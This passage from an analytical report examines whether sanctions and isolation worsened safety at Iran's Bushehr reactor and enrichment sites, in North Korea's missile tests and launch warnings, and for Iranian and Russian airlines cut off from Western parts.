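France's earlier refusal to supply uranium may have encouraged Iran to build its enrichment plants. In the 1970s Iran had bought a 10 percent share in a French enrichment plant. When it asked for its share of the uranium in 1991, France refused, citing existing sanctions. Iran has since pointed to that refusal as proof that it had to make its own fuel. Iran had already begun concealing nuclear work by 1991, so the French decision was at most one motive. Still, the refusal strengthened the case for building plants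 that later worried France and its allies far more than supplying reactor fuel would have.

### A Russian reactor with German parts

Bushehr had contact with foreign engineers throughout its construction, but not always with those who knew the original design. The German company Siemens KWU began building two reactors there in 1975 and abandoned them in 1979 after the Islamic revolution. Iraqi aircraft bombed the site in the 1980s. When Russia agreed in 1995 to complete one reactor, the AEOI insisted that it use the structures and equipment the Germans had left behind. Albright and Stricker (2011), in *Iran Signals Continued Delay in Ratifying Nuclear Safety Pact*, attribute this demand to cost and the need to win the Iranian government's approval.

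The Russian contractor asked Germany for help and got none. It found 47,000 pieces of old equipment acceptable. Another 11,000 seemed to work, but the contractor had to reconstruct their missing specifications and manuals. Germany's refusal therefore deprived the project of safety information that the original designers might have had. But Iran had created the need for that information by choosing to put 20-year-old German parts into a Russian reactor.

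One of those parts caused the worst of the start-up problems. In February 2011, a German pump from the 1970s broke and may have shed metal into the cooling water. Fragments could have damaged the fuel, so technicians removed, checked and cleaned it. The reactor started that May. In October 2012 its operators unloaded the fuel again after only two months' use, apparently because they had found more fragments from the same pump.

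Iran was not very open about these troubles. Russian workers said that a leak from the pool for used fuel had caused significant flooding in October 2010, but the AEOI's chief called it insignificant. Because foreigners worked at Bushehr, outsiders had a second account, which they seldom had for the enrichment plants. But having Russians there did not guarantee candor. In May 2012 a Russian nuclear official said there was "not a single Iranian operator at Bushehr", yet when the fuel was removed again that October, the IAEA apparently did not get a full explanation. Russia was selling reactors around the world, so it had its own reasons to play down a problem with one.

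### The regulator in 2010

Iran invited the IAEA to review its nuclear regulator, the Iran Nuclear Regulatory Authority (INRA), before the Bushehr reactor started. Eight senior regulators from seven countries spent ten days on the review in February and March 2010. In the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission to the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2010), they praised INRA's dedicated staff and concluded that it was regulating Bushehr effectively. They thought it acted independently in practice. But INRA was part of the AEOI, which promoted nuclear power, and the head of the AEOI nominated INRA's president. The reviewers called this a potential conflict of interest. Several years earlier, Iran had drafted a law with the IAEA's help to separate the two bodies, but parliament had not yet received it.

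INRA was also badly understaffed. Nine employees reviewed safety analyses for Bushehr and nine other nuclear installations, and only two had the ideal training in nuclear engineering. Civil service rules had let INRA replace only half of the experts who retired, and its salaries were far below those of private companies. No one had yet carried out a full emergency exercise around Bushehr.

The reviewers were particularly concerned that nobody in Iran could independently check the Russian supplier's safety calculations, because the country lacked the necessary computer codes. INRA relied on a Russian consulting firm, which confirmed only that the Russian regulator had certified the supplier's codes. This mattered more at Bushehr than at a standard Russian plant because Bushehr's design had unusual features. The supplier and the consultant also sometimes cited an American regulatory guide to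 justify giving INRA less information. Contact with a single supplier country gave Iran a great deal of help, including inspectors inside Russian factories, but no independent check of the supplier's calculations.

Export controls may have made the codes harder to obtain, as they had limited Soviet access to computers. But the reviewers suggested steps that did not depend on lifting the controls. INRA could have consultants in Iran or abroad run some of the calculations, and it could use its contacts with other countries that operated Russian reactors. Sanctions also do not explain why the regulator was part of the AEOI. The Indian and Soviet regulators had lacked independence too.

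### Did sanctions keep Iran out of safety meetings?

Albright and Stricker cite an American expert on the IAEA mission who said in early 2011 that sanctions had kept Iran out of the agency's nuclear safety meetings and that this had hurt the education of Iranian regulators. In Vienna that June, Abbasi-Davani accused the IAEA of preventing some Iranian experts from attending scientific meetings, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran invites UN atom chief to see nuclear sites*. Gerami (2011), in *Nuclear safety in Iran, post-Fukushima*, says more specifically that Iranians had trouble getting visas from the countries that hosted the meetings.

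The exclusion was not complete. The 2010 review describes INRA as an active participant in IAEA activities, including the committees that write safety standards. The IAEA had prepared a course for 20 INRA staff that included training at nuclear sites in Bulgaria and Hungary. A fourth round of UN sanctions followed in June 2010, so access may have worsened after the review. Abbasi-Davani, Iran's nuclear chief, was under travel sanctions but could attend an IAEA conference in Vienna because meetings under UN auspices were exempt, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran nuke chief to speak at IAEA conference in Vienna*. An ordinary engineer applying for a visa to a workshop elsewhere might have had more difficulty.

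Iran also turned down help that required no visas for its own experts. Since 2002 the IAEA had been offering to send a team to review Bushehr's safety before the reactor began operating. Gerami writes that Iran had ignored the offer, although such visits are routine for member states and especially recommended for countries with their first plant. Sanctions do not explain why Iran ignored the offer, though they probably deprived its regulators of some useful contact.

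### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Iran's absence from the Convention on Nuclear Safety is a better test of the claim that sanctions are to blame. Governments adopted the convention in 1994, in response to Chernobyl. Members review and ask questions about each other's reports on the safety of their nuclear plants, but the convention has no inspectors who can shut a reactor down. In TimesLIVE's *UN nuclear agency urges Iran to join safety forum* (2011), the IAEA's deputy director general, Denis Flory, said Iran would be the only country running a nuclear power plant outside the convention. Iran's neighbors had particular reason to care, since Bushehr is closer to six Arab capitals than to Tehran.

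Iranian officials told the 2010 reviewers that a proposal to join the convention was already before parliament and that they expected a decision before the reactor started up. In June 2011, a month after startup, Abbasi-Davani said Iran first had to consider whether the convention conflicted with its rights. The IAEA's treaty record, updated in February 2026, still lists Iran as a non-party.

No sanction prevented Iran from joining the Convention on Nuclear Safety. India and Pakistan both ratified it while under bans on nuclear trade. In 2000, Iran joined two other safety agreements, which cover notification of nuclear accidents and assistance after them. Those agreements require action mainly after an accident, while the convention would have let other countries question Iran about Bushehr every few years.

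Iran's handling of a sister agreement on used fuel and radioactive waste suggests that domestic politics caused much of the delay. In July 2019, after three years of legal study, the Iranian parliament voted 138 to 4 to join it. The AEOI's spokesman assured members that the agreement would place no restrictions on Iran, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Accession Bill to the Joint Convention on Spent Fuel* (2019). Members still attached several reservations. That December they amended the bill to add constitutional conditions, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Accession Bill to the Joint Convention* (2019). Iran had not joined by February 2026.

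Isolation influenced the debate. Under one reservation, international cooperation under the agreement had to include making it easier for Iran to buy equipment and know-how for managing waste safely. Iranian legislators evidently hoped to use a safety agreement to get around trade restrictions. They may also have distrusted any new commitment to the IAEA, which was investigating possible weapons work. But Iran could have overcome these reasons for hesitation even if no sanctions were lifted.

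### Safeguards are not safety reviews

The IAEA carries out both safeguards inspections and safety reviews in Iran. Safeguards inspectors check that nobody has diverted uranium to weapons, mainly by measuring and accounting for it. For example, the IAEA (2011) confirmed that Natanz had produced 3,135 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride by October 2010. Safety reviewers examine whether pumps, operators and regulators would prevent an accident. States that have signed safeguards agreements must accept safeguards inspections, but a safety review takes place only if the state invites it, and the state can ignore its advice.

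Iran has sometimes blurred this distinction. In 2011 its ambassador to the IAEA said the agency monitored "every safety matter". Flory answered that the agency did not monitor safety at Bushehr or any other nuclear plant, and had no basis for saying that Bushehr met all IAEA standards.

Safeguards inspectors can still learn something about quality. They count machines and visit the halls, and the 20 percent breakage rate for the advanced centrifuges came from their reports. If inspectors lose access, outsiders will have even less evidence about how well the plants work.

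### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Soon afterward, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA and demanded guarantees for the safety of its sites and scientists, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025). The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025) reports that the law requires Iran's Supreme National Security Council to approve every inspection.

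The suspension may also have included safety work. An Iranian legislator said it covered both safeguards and non-safeguards agreements, according to Afghanistan International's *Iranian Parliament Votes To Suspend Cooperation With UN Nuclear Watchdog* (2025).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, starting a war that had lasted nine months by late November. News agencies disagree about how much the war has affected nuclear sites. AFP reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, carried by Hürriyet Daily News, that nuclear facilities had been hit again, while Reuters wrote that there had been no major strikes on them since June 2025.

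As of mid-November 2026, the IAEA had not entered any of the bombed sites since the June 2025 strikes. It could not account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which before those strikes included about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. It also did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which its inspectors had been due to visit on the day the bombing began. The only place they had inspected was Bushehr, most recently from September 12 to 15, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That was a safeguards inspection, so it is not evidence that the reactor was safe.

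Iran argues that the United States would learn what inspectors found and could use it to choose targets. It also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. Its fear of attack is reasonable, because its declared sites have been bombed. But Iran restricted inspectors long before 2025, and that fear also gives it a convenient reason to hide the uranium. Letting inspectors into Bushehr is consistent with either fear of attack or a wish to hide material, because Iran has less to protect or conceal there.

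The standoff has left outsiders with almost no information about the safety of the bombed plants. After the 2025 strikes, Iran said the plants were too dangerous to inspect, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November 2026 that the IAEA's head saw no technical reason for inspectors to stay away. Uranium hexafluoride could be leaking inside the damaged buildings, where Iranian workers would be the first exposed, but no independent expert has been able to check.

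The war also made Bushehr less safe, which had avoided most of the isolation imposed on the other sites. On April 4, 2026, a strike inside the plant's perimeter killed a member of the security staff and damaged a support building. WANO, the nuclear operators' association, said there were no reports of damage to safety systems and that radiation levels were normal.

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, evacuated hundreds of staff. By August 10, only 25 Russian specialists were at the site, including five who had just returned, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). In November, Rosatom planned to increase its staff there to 300, according to Press TV's *Rosatom to increase personnel at Iran’s Bushehr nuclear plant to 300* (2026). Sputnik's *Iran's Bushehr NPP Reconnected to National Grid After Planned Maintenance* (2026)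 reported that the AEOI announced on November 28 that the reactor was back on the grid after planned maintenance.

Iranian operators evidently kept the Bushehr plant running with far fewer Russians than usual, 14 years after a Russian official said that none of the operators were Iranian. It is unknown how much maintenance they postponed in those months, because news of the plant's recovery comes mainly from the two governments that run it.

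## North Korea's missile tests

North Korea is more isolated than Iran, but its missile tests are easier to observe than Iran's centrifuges because foreign radars and satellites can track missiles in flight. UN Security Council resolutions forbid North Korea to launch anything that uses ballistic missile technology, even to put a satellite into orbit. They also ban scientific and technical cooperation with the country, according to *DPRK 'Space Launches'* (2024), a legal brief from the US Indo-Pacific Command (USINDOPACOM).

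A careful missile program protects its launch crews from explosions on the ground and people under the flight path from falling wreckage. It warns pilots and ships to avoid areas where the missile and its discarded stages may fall. It also tells other governments enough that they do not mistake a test for an attack. A low failure rate does not guarantee any of this, since a missile that works perfectly can still fly through an uncleared air route.

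### How often the missiles fail

North Korea's missile program began with foreign help. The Soviet Union trained North Koreans to build and operate rocket launchers in the 1960s and early 1970s. In 1976 the country obtained the Scud-B, a Soviet short-range missile, through Egypt, and its engineers learned to copy it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) estimates that about half of North Korea's launches failed up to 1994, 23 percent between 1994 and 2011, and 15 percent between 2011 and 2023. The missiles became more reliable even as UN sanctions on the program, which began in 2006, isolated the country further.

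The most detailed public record comes from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), an American research institute. NTI's *The CNS North Korea Missile Test Database* covers missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers, which leaves out rocket artillery. By October 2022 it listed 204 missiles, of which 156 had succeeded and 32 had failed, according to The Newsmen's *76% of North Korea's missile tests since 1984 successful*. The results of the other 16 were unknown. The Asia Business Daily's *76% Success Rate North Missile... Where Did It Get the Technology From?* gives the database's figures for certain years:

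| Period | Missiles launched | Known successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–92 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2006 | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 2009 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| 2013 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 2014 | 19 | 19 | 100% |
| 2022, to October | 44 | 27 | 61% |

Four of the missiles North Korea tested in 2022 definitely failed. Another 13 had no clear result, so the failure rate that year could be between 9 and 39 percent.

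The overall failure rate also depends on which missiles North Korea fires. In *Understanding North Korea's Missile Tests*, Cotton used the CNS database to separate old designs from new ones. In the first years after Kim Jong Un took power in 2011, North Korea launched 33 older Scud and Nodong missiles, and only two failed. Many of these launches were army drills for war. New designs did much worse. Between April and June 2016, five of six launches of the Musudan, a new intermediate-range missile, failed. The failure rate can therefore fall because the army holds more drills, without engineers becoming more careful. Launches of older or established types remain frequent. North Korea fired around a dozen short-range missiles on October 29, 2026, and several more on November 4, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea fires multiple missiles toward East Sea* (2026).

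New rockets also failed often in countries that were not isolated. The United States tried to launch 11 satellites with its Vanguard rocket between 1957 and 1959, and only three reached orbit. North Korea's record is similar, with three successes in nine attempts between 1998 and 2024. The Soviet Union lost its first two Kosmos satellite rockets in 1961, although it had based them on an existing missile. Of the 164 rockets of that type, 20 failed (12 percent). A later type, based on a larger missile, failed in 24 of 462 launches (5 percent).

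Frequent failures of new designs are therefore weak evidence that isolation made North Korean engineers careless. Isolation may instead have slowed them down. The US Vanguard team attempted 11 satellite launches in less than two years, while North Korea attempted nine over 26 years. But poverty and diplomacy could also explain the slow pace. North Korea stopped testing long-range missiles for several years after its 1998 launch because of talks with the United States.

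### Failures that endangered people

The best-documented dangerous failure happened on April 28, 2017. North Korea had already failed twice that month to fly the Hwasong-12, a new intermediate-range missile, from the coastal town of Sinpo. It made the next attempt from an inland airfield at Pukchang. The Diplomat (2018) reported that the engines failed after about a minute and that the missile fell on a complex of industrial or agricultural buildings in the city of Tokchon, 39 kilometers away.

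The account of the engine failure came from one unnamed US government source. The evidence of damage is stronger, because satellite pictures show that the damage appeared between April 26 and 29. The Pentagon would not confirm the details, according to Global News' *North Korea accidentally hit its own city in a missile test*. The missile very probably hit the complex, but nobody outside North Korea knows whether it killed anyone. The Diplomat wrote that casualties were likely to be few, given the time of day and the point of impact. However, homes and shops seemed to be next to the complex, and the missile's fuel and oxidizer ignite on contact with each other.

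Launching the missile inland, from Pukchang, was careless. A missile that fails after launch from Sinpo will probably fall into the sea, and this type had just failed there twice. Sanctions did not force North Korea to move the test to Pukchang. The reason was probably military, since an army that can fire from many places is harder to disarm in a surprise attack. In 2017 North Korea also launched missiles from Pyongyang's international airport. If isolation contributed to these choices, it more likely did so by making North Korea fear an attack than by causing a shortage of parts.

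Outsiders know almost nothing about accidents involving North Korean launch crews. Other governments have hidden deaths from launch accidents. In 1960 a Soviet missile exploded on its pad and killed dozens of people, and the government concealed the disaster for nearly 30 years. China has never fully accounted for the deaths caused by a rocket that crashed near a populated area in 1996.

North Korea has taken some precautions for its neighbors. Its 1998 rocket flew over Japan's main island before exploding. North Korea later moved satellite launches to Sohae, on the west coast, where rockets can head south over the sea, although two of them passed over Okinawa. It also usually fires its longest-range missiles almost straight up, so they land in the Sea of Japan without crossing Japan. One launched on February 18, 2023, rose to about 5,700 kilometers but landed only 989 kilometers away, according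 to *DPRK* (2023), a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

North Korea fired two Hwasong-12s over Japan in 2017 and another in 2022. The Diplomat warned that if such a missile failed at the wrong moment, its path could look like an attack on Japan. Even ordinary tests cause alarm. After a launch on January 10, 2022, American authorities briefly grounded aircraft on the West Coast.

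### Warnings to aircraft and ships

Advance warning is a useful measure of care because it takes little effort and no foreign technology. A government only has to announce when it will launch and where the debris may fall. North Korea also can't blame exclusion when it gives no warning, because it belongs to both the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping.

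It has announced most of its satellite launches, but the warnings have become shorter and have gone to fewer organizations:

| Satellite launch | Known advance notice |
|---|---|
| August 1998 | None |
| April 2009 | IMO, more than three weeks ahead |
| February 2016 | IMO |
| May 2023 | Japan's coast guard, two days ahead, and the IMO, one day ahead |
| November 2023 | Japan's coast guard, one day ahead |
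| May 2024 | Japan's coast guard |

In 2009 North Korea sent the International Maritime Organization (IMO) the dates and times of the launch and the coordinates of two danger areas (Marine Link, 2009). In May 2023 it notified the IMO but not the International Civil Aviation Organization, according to a briefing by the UN's political chief (DiCarlo, 2023, *DiCarlo calls for unity and action in the Security Council*). By November it had stopped notifying either agency, according to UN News' *DPR Korea*.

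Ships can be warned of a launch even if North Korea leaves out the IMO. The agency told Reuters in 2023 that writing to it directly was a courtesy, because warnings reach ships through a separate system, Park and Yim reported. Japan coordinates that system for the waters around Korea. The rules require five days' notice, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea "Unfair and Illegal Anti-Republic Resolution"*, so the two days that North Korea gave in May 2023 were too few. Its notice that November covered November 22 to December 1, but the rocket took off at 10:43 p.m. on November 21, according to CSIS's *The Fruits of Kim-Putin Summitry*. A captain relying on the notice would have thought the area was still safe.

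North Korea has been less willing to announce missile tests. *North Korea agrees to warn of activity hazardous to aviation* (Arab News, 2018) cites an adviser to airlines who said that the country had warned of all its missile launches until around 2014 and then gradually stopped. "All" is probably too strong, because North Korea gave no notice of its 1998 launch over Japan. By 2016 airlines were avoiding North Korean airspace completely. The hazard extended beyond that airspace, since the February 2023 missile probably came down near international air routes.

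Sanctions do not explain this pattern well. North Korea announced its 2009 satellite launch three years after the UN imposed sanctions, and it announced another in 2016. In May 2018, with sanctions tighter than ever, it promised ICAO full notice of anything dangerous to aviation. The promise came two weeks after the leaders of North and South Korea held their first summit in years. North Korea also stood to gain from it, because it wanted foreign airlines back and a new air route through its airspace. That August it agreed to admit ICAO inspectors, according to Williams (2018), *DPRK to Permit ICAO Inspections*. It resumed missile tests in May 2019, after talks with Washington had stalled, and by 2023 UN officials were again complaining about launches without warning.

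International condemnation may have discouraged North Korea from giving notice of some launches. In *Strengthening Measures for Ensuring the Safety of International Shipping* (2023), an IMO committee condemned North Korea for firing missiles without proper notice. North Korea complained that the committee had approved the text on May 31, the same day as a satellite launch that North Korea had announced. Four days later, its state news agency published Kim Myong Chol's *IMO Reduced into Tool for White House* (2023), which argued that the committee's response had made advance notice "no longer necessary".

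The complaint was partly an excuse, because the resolution concerned launches that North Korea had not announced. But the UN ban does little to reward North Korea for being careful. It forbids every launch, announced or not, and the Security Council had condemned the 2009 launch even though North Korea gave weeks of notice. North Korea also gains a military advantage by giving no warning, because its enemies then don't know when to watch. Rivals can still agree to warn each other if both sides benefit, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988 for launches of long-range missiles.

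### Blame and honest reporting

North Korea now admits when a satellite launch fails. It blamed a failure in May 2023 on the low reliability of a new engine and fuel, and another that August on an error in the system that destroys a rocket in an emergency. After a further failure in May 2024, it blamed a newly developed engine that burned petroleum with liquid oxygen, according to a briefing to the United Nations. In 2009, it claimed success even though its rocket and satellite fell into the sea.

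This is an improvement, but North Korea could hardly have hidden these failures, since it had announced the launches and foreign militaries were watching. It has been less open about missiles. State media published no pictures of the three Hwasong-12 failures of April 2017 at the time. Pictures appeared that July in a slideshow at a concert celebrating the country's first successful test of an intercontinental missile, but they did not show what had happened at Tokchon.

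A naval accident shows how the leadership can treat people responsible for a failure. On May 21, 2025, a new 5,000-ton destroyer was badly damaged as workers launched it at Chongjin in front of Kim Jong Un. Kim called the accident a criminal act caused by "carelessness, irresponsibility, and unscientific empiricism", according to NK Insider's *Serious accident during destroyer launch*. He ordered workers to repair the ship before a party meeting in late June. Sexton (2025) reported in *North Korea arrests 4th official over failed warship launch* that the authorities had arrested four officials within five days. South Korea doubted the North's account of the damage.

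Kim had called the accident a crime before the investigation began, so investigators had little freedom to blame the design or the schedule. Anyone who admitted an honest mistake would have incriminated themselves. The next engineer who doubts a piece of equipment may also keep quiet, especially if Kim plans to attend. Fear can make workers follow written rules more closely, but it also discourages them from telling managers that a rule is wrong.

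The penalties may be extreme. The Maritime Executive's *North Korea Arrests Three Mid-Level Officials Over Failed Warship Launch* repeats a report by Daily NK, a website about North Korea, that the authorities killed two nuclear plant engineers for missing technical targets. Outsiders have not been able to confirm the report. Isolation deprives North Korean engineers of foreign colleagues they might more safely tell about a problem, although sanctions did not create this system of punishment.

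### Was sabotage responsible?

In March 2017, American press reports said that President Barack Obama had ordered cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile program three years earlier. Some people then attributed the Musudan failures to sabotage. Sabotage is possible, but the test record can be explained without it. All 19 missiles in the CNS database for 2014 succeeded, and the older designs kept working well while the new ones failed.

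This pattern does not rule out sabotage, because saboteurs might have found it easier to tamper with parts for a new missile than with missiles already in storage. But design faults would produce the same pattern, as they did with Vanguard. The Hwasong-12 flew successfully on May 14, 2017, 16 days after the accident at Tokchon, which suggests that engineers had found an ordinary fault and fixed it. Researchers could examine the Stuxnet virus used at Natanz, but nobody has published comparable evidence of an attack on a North Korean missile.

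### Russian help since 2023

In September 2023 Kim visited a Russian space center, where President Vladimir Putin said Russia would help North Korea build satellites, DW reported. Two months later North Korea put a spy satellite into orbit, after failed attempts in May and August. CSIS calls the success a direct result of Russian assistance. The timing is consistent with that, but the rocket was the same model that had failed twice, and North Korean engineers had already identified causes for both failures. They might have succeeded on the third attempt without Russian help.

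The next launch, in May 2024, used a newly developed engine and failed during the first stage. A first-flight failure is unsurprising for a new design, even if Russians helped with the engine. The evidence of improvement is stronger for weapons. Ukrainian officials said in early 2025 that the North Korean missiles Russia was firing at Ukraine had become much more accurate. The manufacturers may have learned something from combat that they had not learned from tests at home.

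Closer ties with Russia did not lead North Korea to give better warnings. Finland used its position as a customer to get a safer Soviet reactor, but there is no sign that Russia asked North Korea to protect aircraft or ships in return for its help. In December 2023, a month after the satellite reached orbit, North Korea fired an intercontinental missile, again without warning aircraft or ships, according to a UN official in Global Issues' *DPR Korea urged to ‘embrace diplomacy’ after latest ballistic missile launch* (2023).

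## Airlines under parts bans in Iran and Russia, and bans that end when safety improves

Airline safety is easier to measure than the safety of missiles or centrifuges. A crashed airliner is hard to hide, and almost every country belongs to ICAO, which sets common standards and audits national regulators. A country's number of accidents per flight is a measure of how careful it is. Iran and Russia stayed in ICAO when other countries stopped selling them parts, so their airlines lost equipment and service but could still follow international standards.

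### Iran's aging fleet

Since 1995 the United States has barred companies from selling aircraft and repair parts to Iran, according to the Iranian news agency Tasnim's *Iran among Top 10 Countries in Observing Flight Safety Standards*. Besides Boeings, the ban affects Airbus and Embraer aircraft, because American components make up more than 25 percent of these planes, according to an opinion article in FlightGlobal.

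IRAM Center's *The Sanctions on Iran's Civil Aviation* explains that Washington makes an exception to its sanctions and generally licenses goods, services and technology that keep American-made passenger aircraft safe. Iranian pilots dispute this and say that shortages of parts have made their aircraft more dangerous.

According to FlightGlobal, an ICAO mission to Iran in April 2005 found that Iranian airlines could not get American replacement parts or equipment with much American content, and that this had reduced flight safety. Iran's supporters have relied on the finding ever since. A 2006 paper submitted to ICAO argued that the United States was violating the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the organization. Another, for ICAO's 2022 assembly, blamed the embargo for many deaths in old aircraft. The finding is good evidence that the safety exception was not working in 2005,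 perhaps because suppliers and banks did not want to risk dealing with Iran even when a license was available. It does not show how many crashes the embargo caused.

The Washington Institute's *Iran's Aviation Accidents Aren't Caused by U.S. Sanctions* makes the opposing case. It notes that Washington allowed a Canadian company to sell Iran helicopters in the early 1990s, and that Tehran had long preferred to buy used aircraft and parts through front companies, partly because those deals paid higher commissions. If so, both corruption and sanctions kept the fleet old.

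In January 2016 the nuclear agreement lifted many sanctions, and Iran arranged to buy hundreds of new airliners. Few of the deals went through, in part because banks still considered Iran too risky. Iran Air had received only three Airbuses and eight smaller turboprops when the United States left the agreement in May 2018. Five more turboprops arrived that August, just before American sanctions returned. Sixteen new aircraft in under three years could hardly have changed the country's accident rate, so the period does little to show whether lifting sanctions makes flying safer.

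Iran's fleet has kept aging. The average airliner is about 28 years old and about 60 percent of passenger aircraft are grounded, according to a report described by Iran International. Airlines strip some planes to repair others. INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, writes that Iran smuggles in parts and entire aircraft. Even a genuine smuggled part can be dangerous, because mechanics replace many parts after a fixed number of flights and can't tell when a part is due if its records are missing or forged.

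### Accident rates and the causes of crashes

AeroSafety World (2011) published accident rates for 2010 from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. The rates are given as accidents per million sectors, where a sector is one flight from takeoff to landing.

| Home region of the airline | Accidents per million sectors, 2010 |
|---|---|
| North America | 1.43 |
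| Europe | 1.45 |
| World | 2.56 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.41 |
| Russia and other former Soviet states | 7.15 |
| Africa | 15.69 |

The accident rate in Iran's region was about twice the world rate, but this average combines Iran with countries whose airlines could buy freely. The rate for African airlines was almost three times that of Iran's region, although most African countries were under no aviation embargo. Poverty and weak regulators can evidently produce a very high accident rate without an embargo. A single year also has few accidents, so these rates can change a lot from year to year.

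Iranian officials describe their country's safety record much more favorably. In *Iran Aviation Survives 4 Years of Sanctions without Incident*, the head of Iran's aviation regulator credits domestic technicians with 6 million flights without an incident since the 2018 sanctions. But a Caspian Airlines jet overran a runway in January 2020 and stopped on a highway. Six million flights in four years would be more than 4,000 a day, so the figure probably includes foreign aircraft crossing Iranian airspace. An earlier head of the regulator told Tasnim that Iran had beaten the world average on seven of eight measures in an ICAO audit. On one of them, Iran's rate of deficiencies was 14.29 percent, barely below the average of 15.08 percent. Such audits examine laws and oversight, so a country can do well in them while its aircraft wear out.

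The crashes had different causes. In 2009 an engine broke apart on a Caspian Airlines Tupolev, and all 168 people aboard died. The aircraft was Russian, so access to American parts would not have prevented the crash, though an airline free to buy Boeings might not have been flying a Tupolev. The embargo is easier to connect to a 2014 crash near Tehran that killed about 40 people. That aircraft was a Ukrainian design that Iran had begun assembling itself. Its engine control failed during takeoff, and an unclear manual had led the pilots to overestimate how much weight it could carry.

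Other disasters had little or nothing to do with parts. When an Iran Aseman turboprop hit a mountain in February 2018, killing 66 people, investigators mainly blamed the crew for flying too low. Two of the worst losses came from missiles. An American warship shot down an Iran Air jet in 1988, killing 290 people, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, killing 176. Attributing every death in Iran's air disasters to sanctions would greatly exaggerate the effect of missing parts.

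### Russia since 2022

Russia lost its suppliers much more suddenly. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain and their allies banned exports of aircraft, parts, maintenance and technical documents to Russia, and Airbus and Boeing stopped supporting Russian airlines. People expected the Western-built fleet to stop flying within months, according to *Russia's Circumvention of Sanctions to Sustain Civil Aviation in 2025*, by a Ukrainian monitoring group in BlackSeaNews, but Russia brought in parts through third countries.

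Russian aviation was already dangerous before the ban. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) analyzed fatal crashes from 2000 to the eve of the invasion. More than 80 percent involved aircraft registered and maintained in Russia, and a passenger was 20 times more likely to die in one of these than in a leased aircraft. The leased planes were mostly Western models owned by foreign companies and overseen by foreign regulators. They were probably also newer and flown by bigger airlines, so foreign oversight can't explain the whole difference. But in 2022 Russia moved these planes to its own register, and they lost that oversight as well as their supply of parts. After an audit that September, ICAO gave Russia a "red flag" that only three other countries had.

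Russian airlines have kept flying partly by using fewer aircraft. Odessa Journal's *Russian airlines have lost nearly 60 aircraft* cites the head of Russia's aviation regulator as saying that airlines withdrew 58 in 2024 because of accidents or because nobody could repair them. By the summer of 2026, 130 of the 673 aircraft at the 11 largest airlines were not flying, according to Kommersant figures reported in HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) reports that the state-controlled Aeroflot Group kept most of its planes flying, while the other large airlines had grounded nearly 30 percent of theirs. S7, the biggest private airline, had grounded 32 percent, largely because of engine problems on its Airbuses.

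Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) reports that nearly a fifth of the largest airlines' planes were still grounded that October, about double the normal rate. Moscow had proposed leasing Vietnamese aircraft with crews and maintenance. Grounded planes are a sign of a parts shortage, but also a sign that somebody refused to fly with worn engines, since an airline with no regard for safety would ground fewer planes.

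Other practices are more worrying. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's airlines face growing crisis as sanctions strangle aircraft maintenance* reports that airlines smuggle components from the United States and Europe. They are also bringing old aircraft back into service, according to Russian Life's *Turbulence (and Cannibalization) for Russian Airlines* (2026). Ural Airlines announced a program to extend the service life of its Airbuses, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Russia's aviation industry has no replacement for Western aircraft*. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making Russian airlines look unsafe, but the program was public. Manufacturers also extend the lives of aircraft, so the practice is not necessarily reckless, but they base the decision on cracks and wear found in the same model all over the world. Ural's engineers have to decide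 without Airbus's help and with far fewer aircraft to learn from.

Contrary to many predictions, no passenger died in the crash of a Boeing or Airbus flown by a Russian airline in the first three years of the ban. The worst Russian airline crash of 2025 killed 48 people when an Antonov An-24, a Soviet model that never depended on Boeing or Airbus, tried to land in bad weather in the Far East. But fatal crashes are so rare that the risk on Boeing and Airbus jets could have risen a lot without causing one in three years, so analysts look at smaller incidents, which are much more common.

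### Why incident counts can rise or fall

Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that incidents had doubled in 2023 although there were fewer flights. Two years later it found a fourfold rise in equipment malfunctions, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). BlackSeaNews' *Russia's Civil Aviation in 2025* made a separate count of unscheduled landings. The totals depend heavily on what each analyst included:

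| Period | What was counted | Total | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to late November 2024 | Malfunctions that led to a canceled flight or emergency landing | Just over 200 | The Moscow Times |
| January to late November 2025 | The same | More than 800 | The Moscow Times |
| January to July 2025 | Unscheduled landings caused by technical faults | Nearly 100 | BlackSeaNews |
| December 1, 2024, to January 20, 2025 | Engine failures | 11 | The Kyiv Independent |

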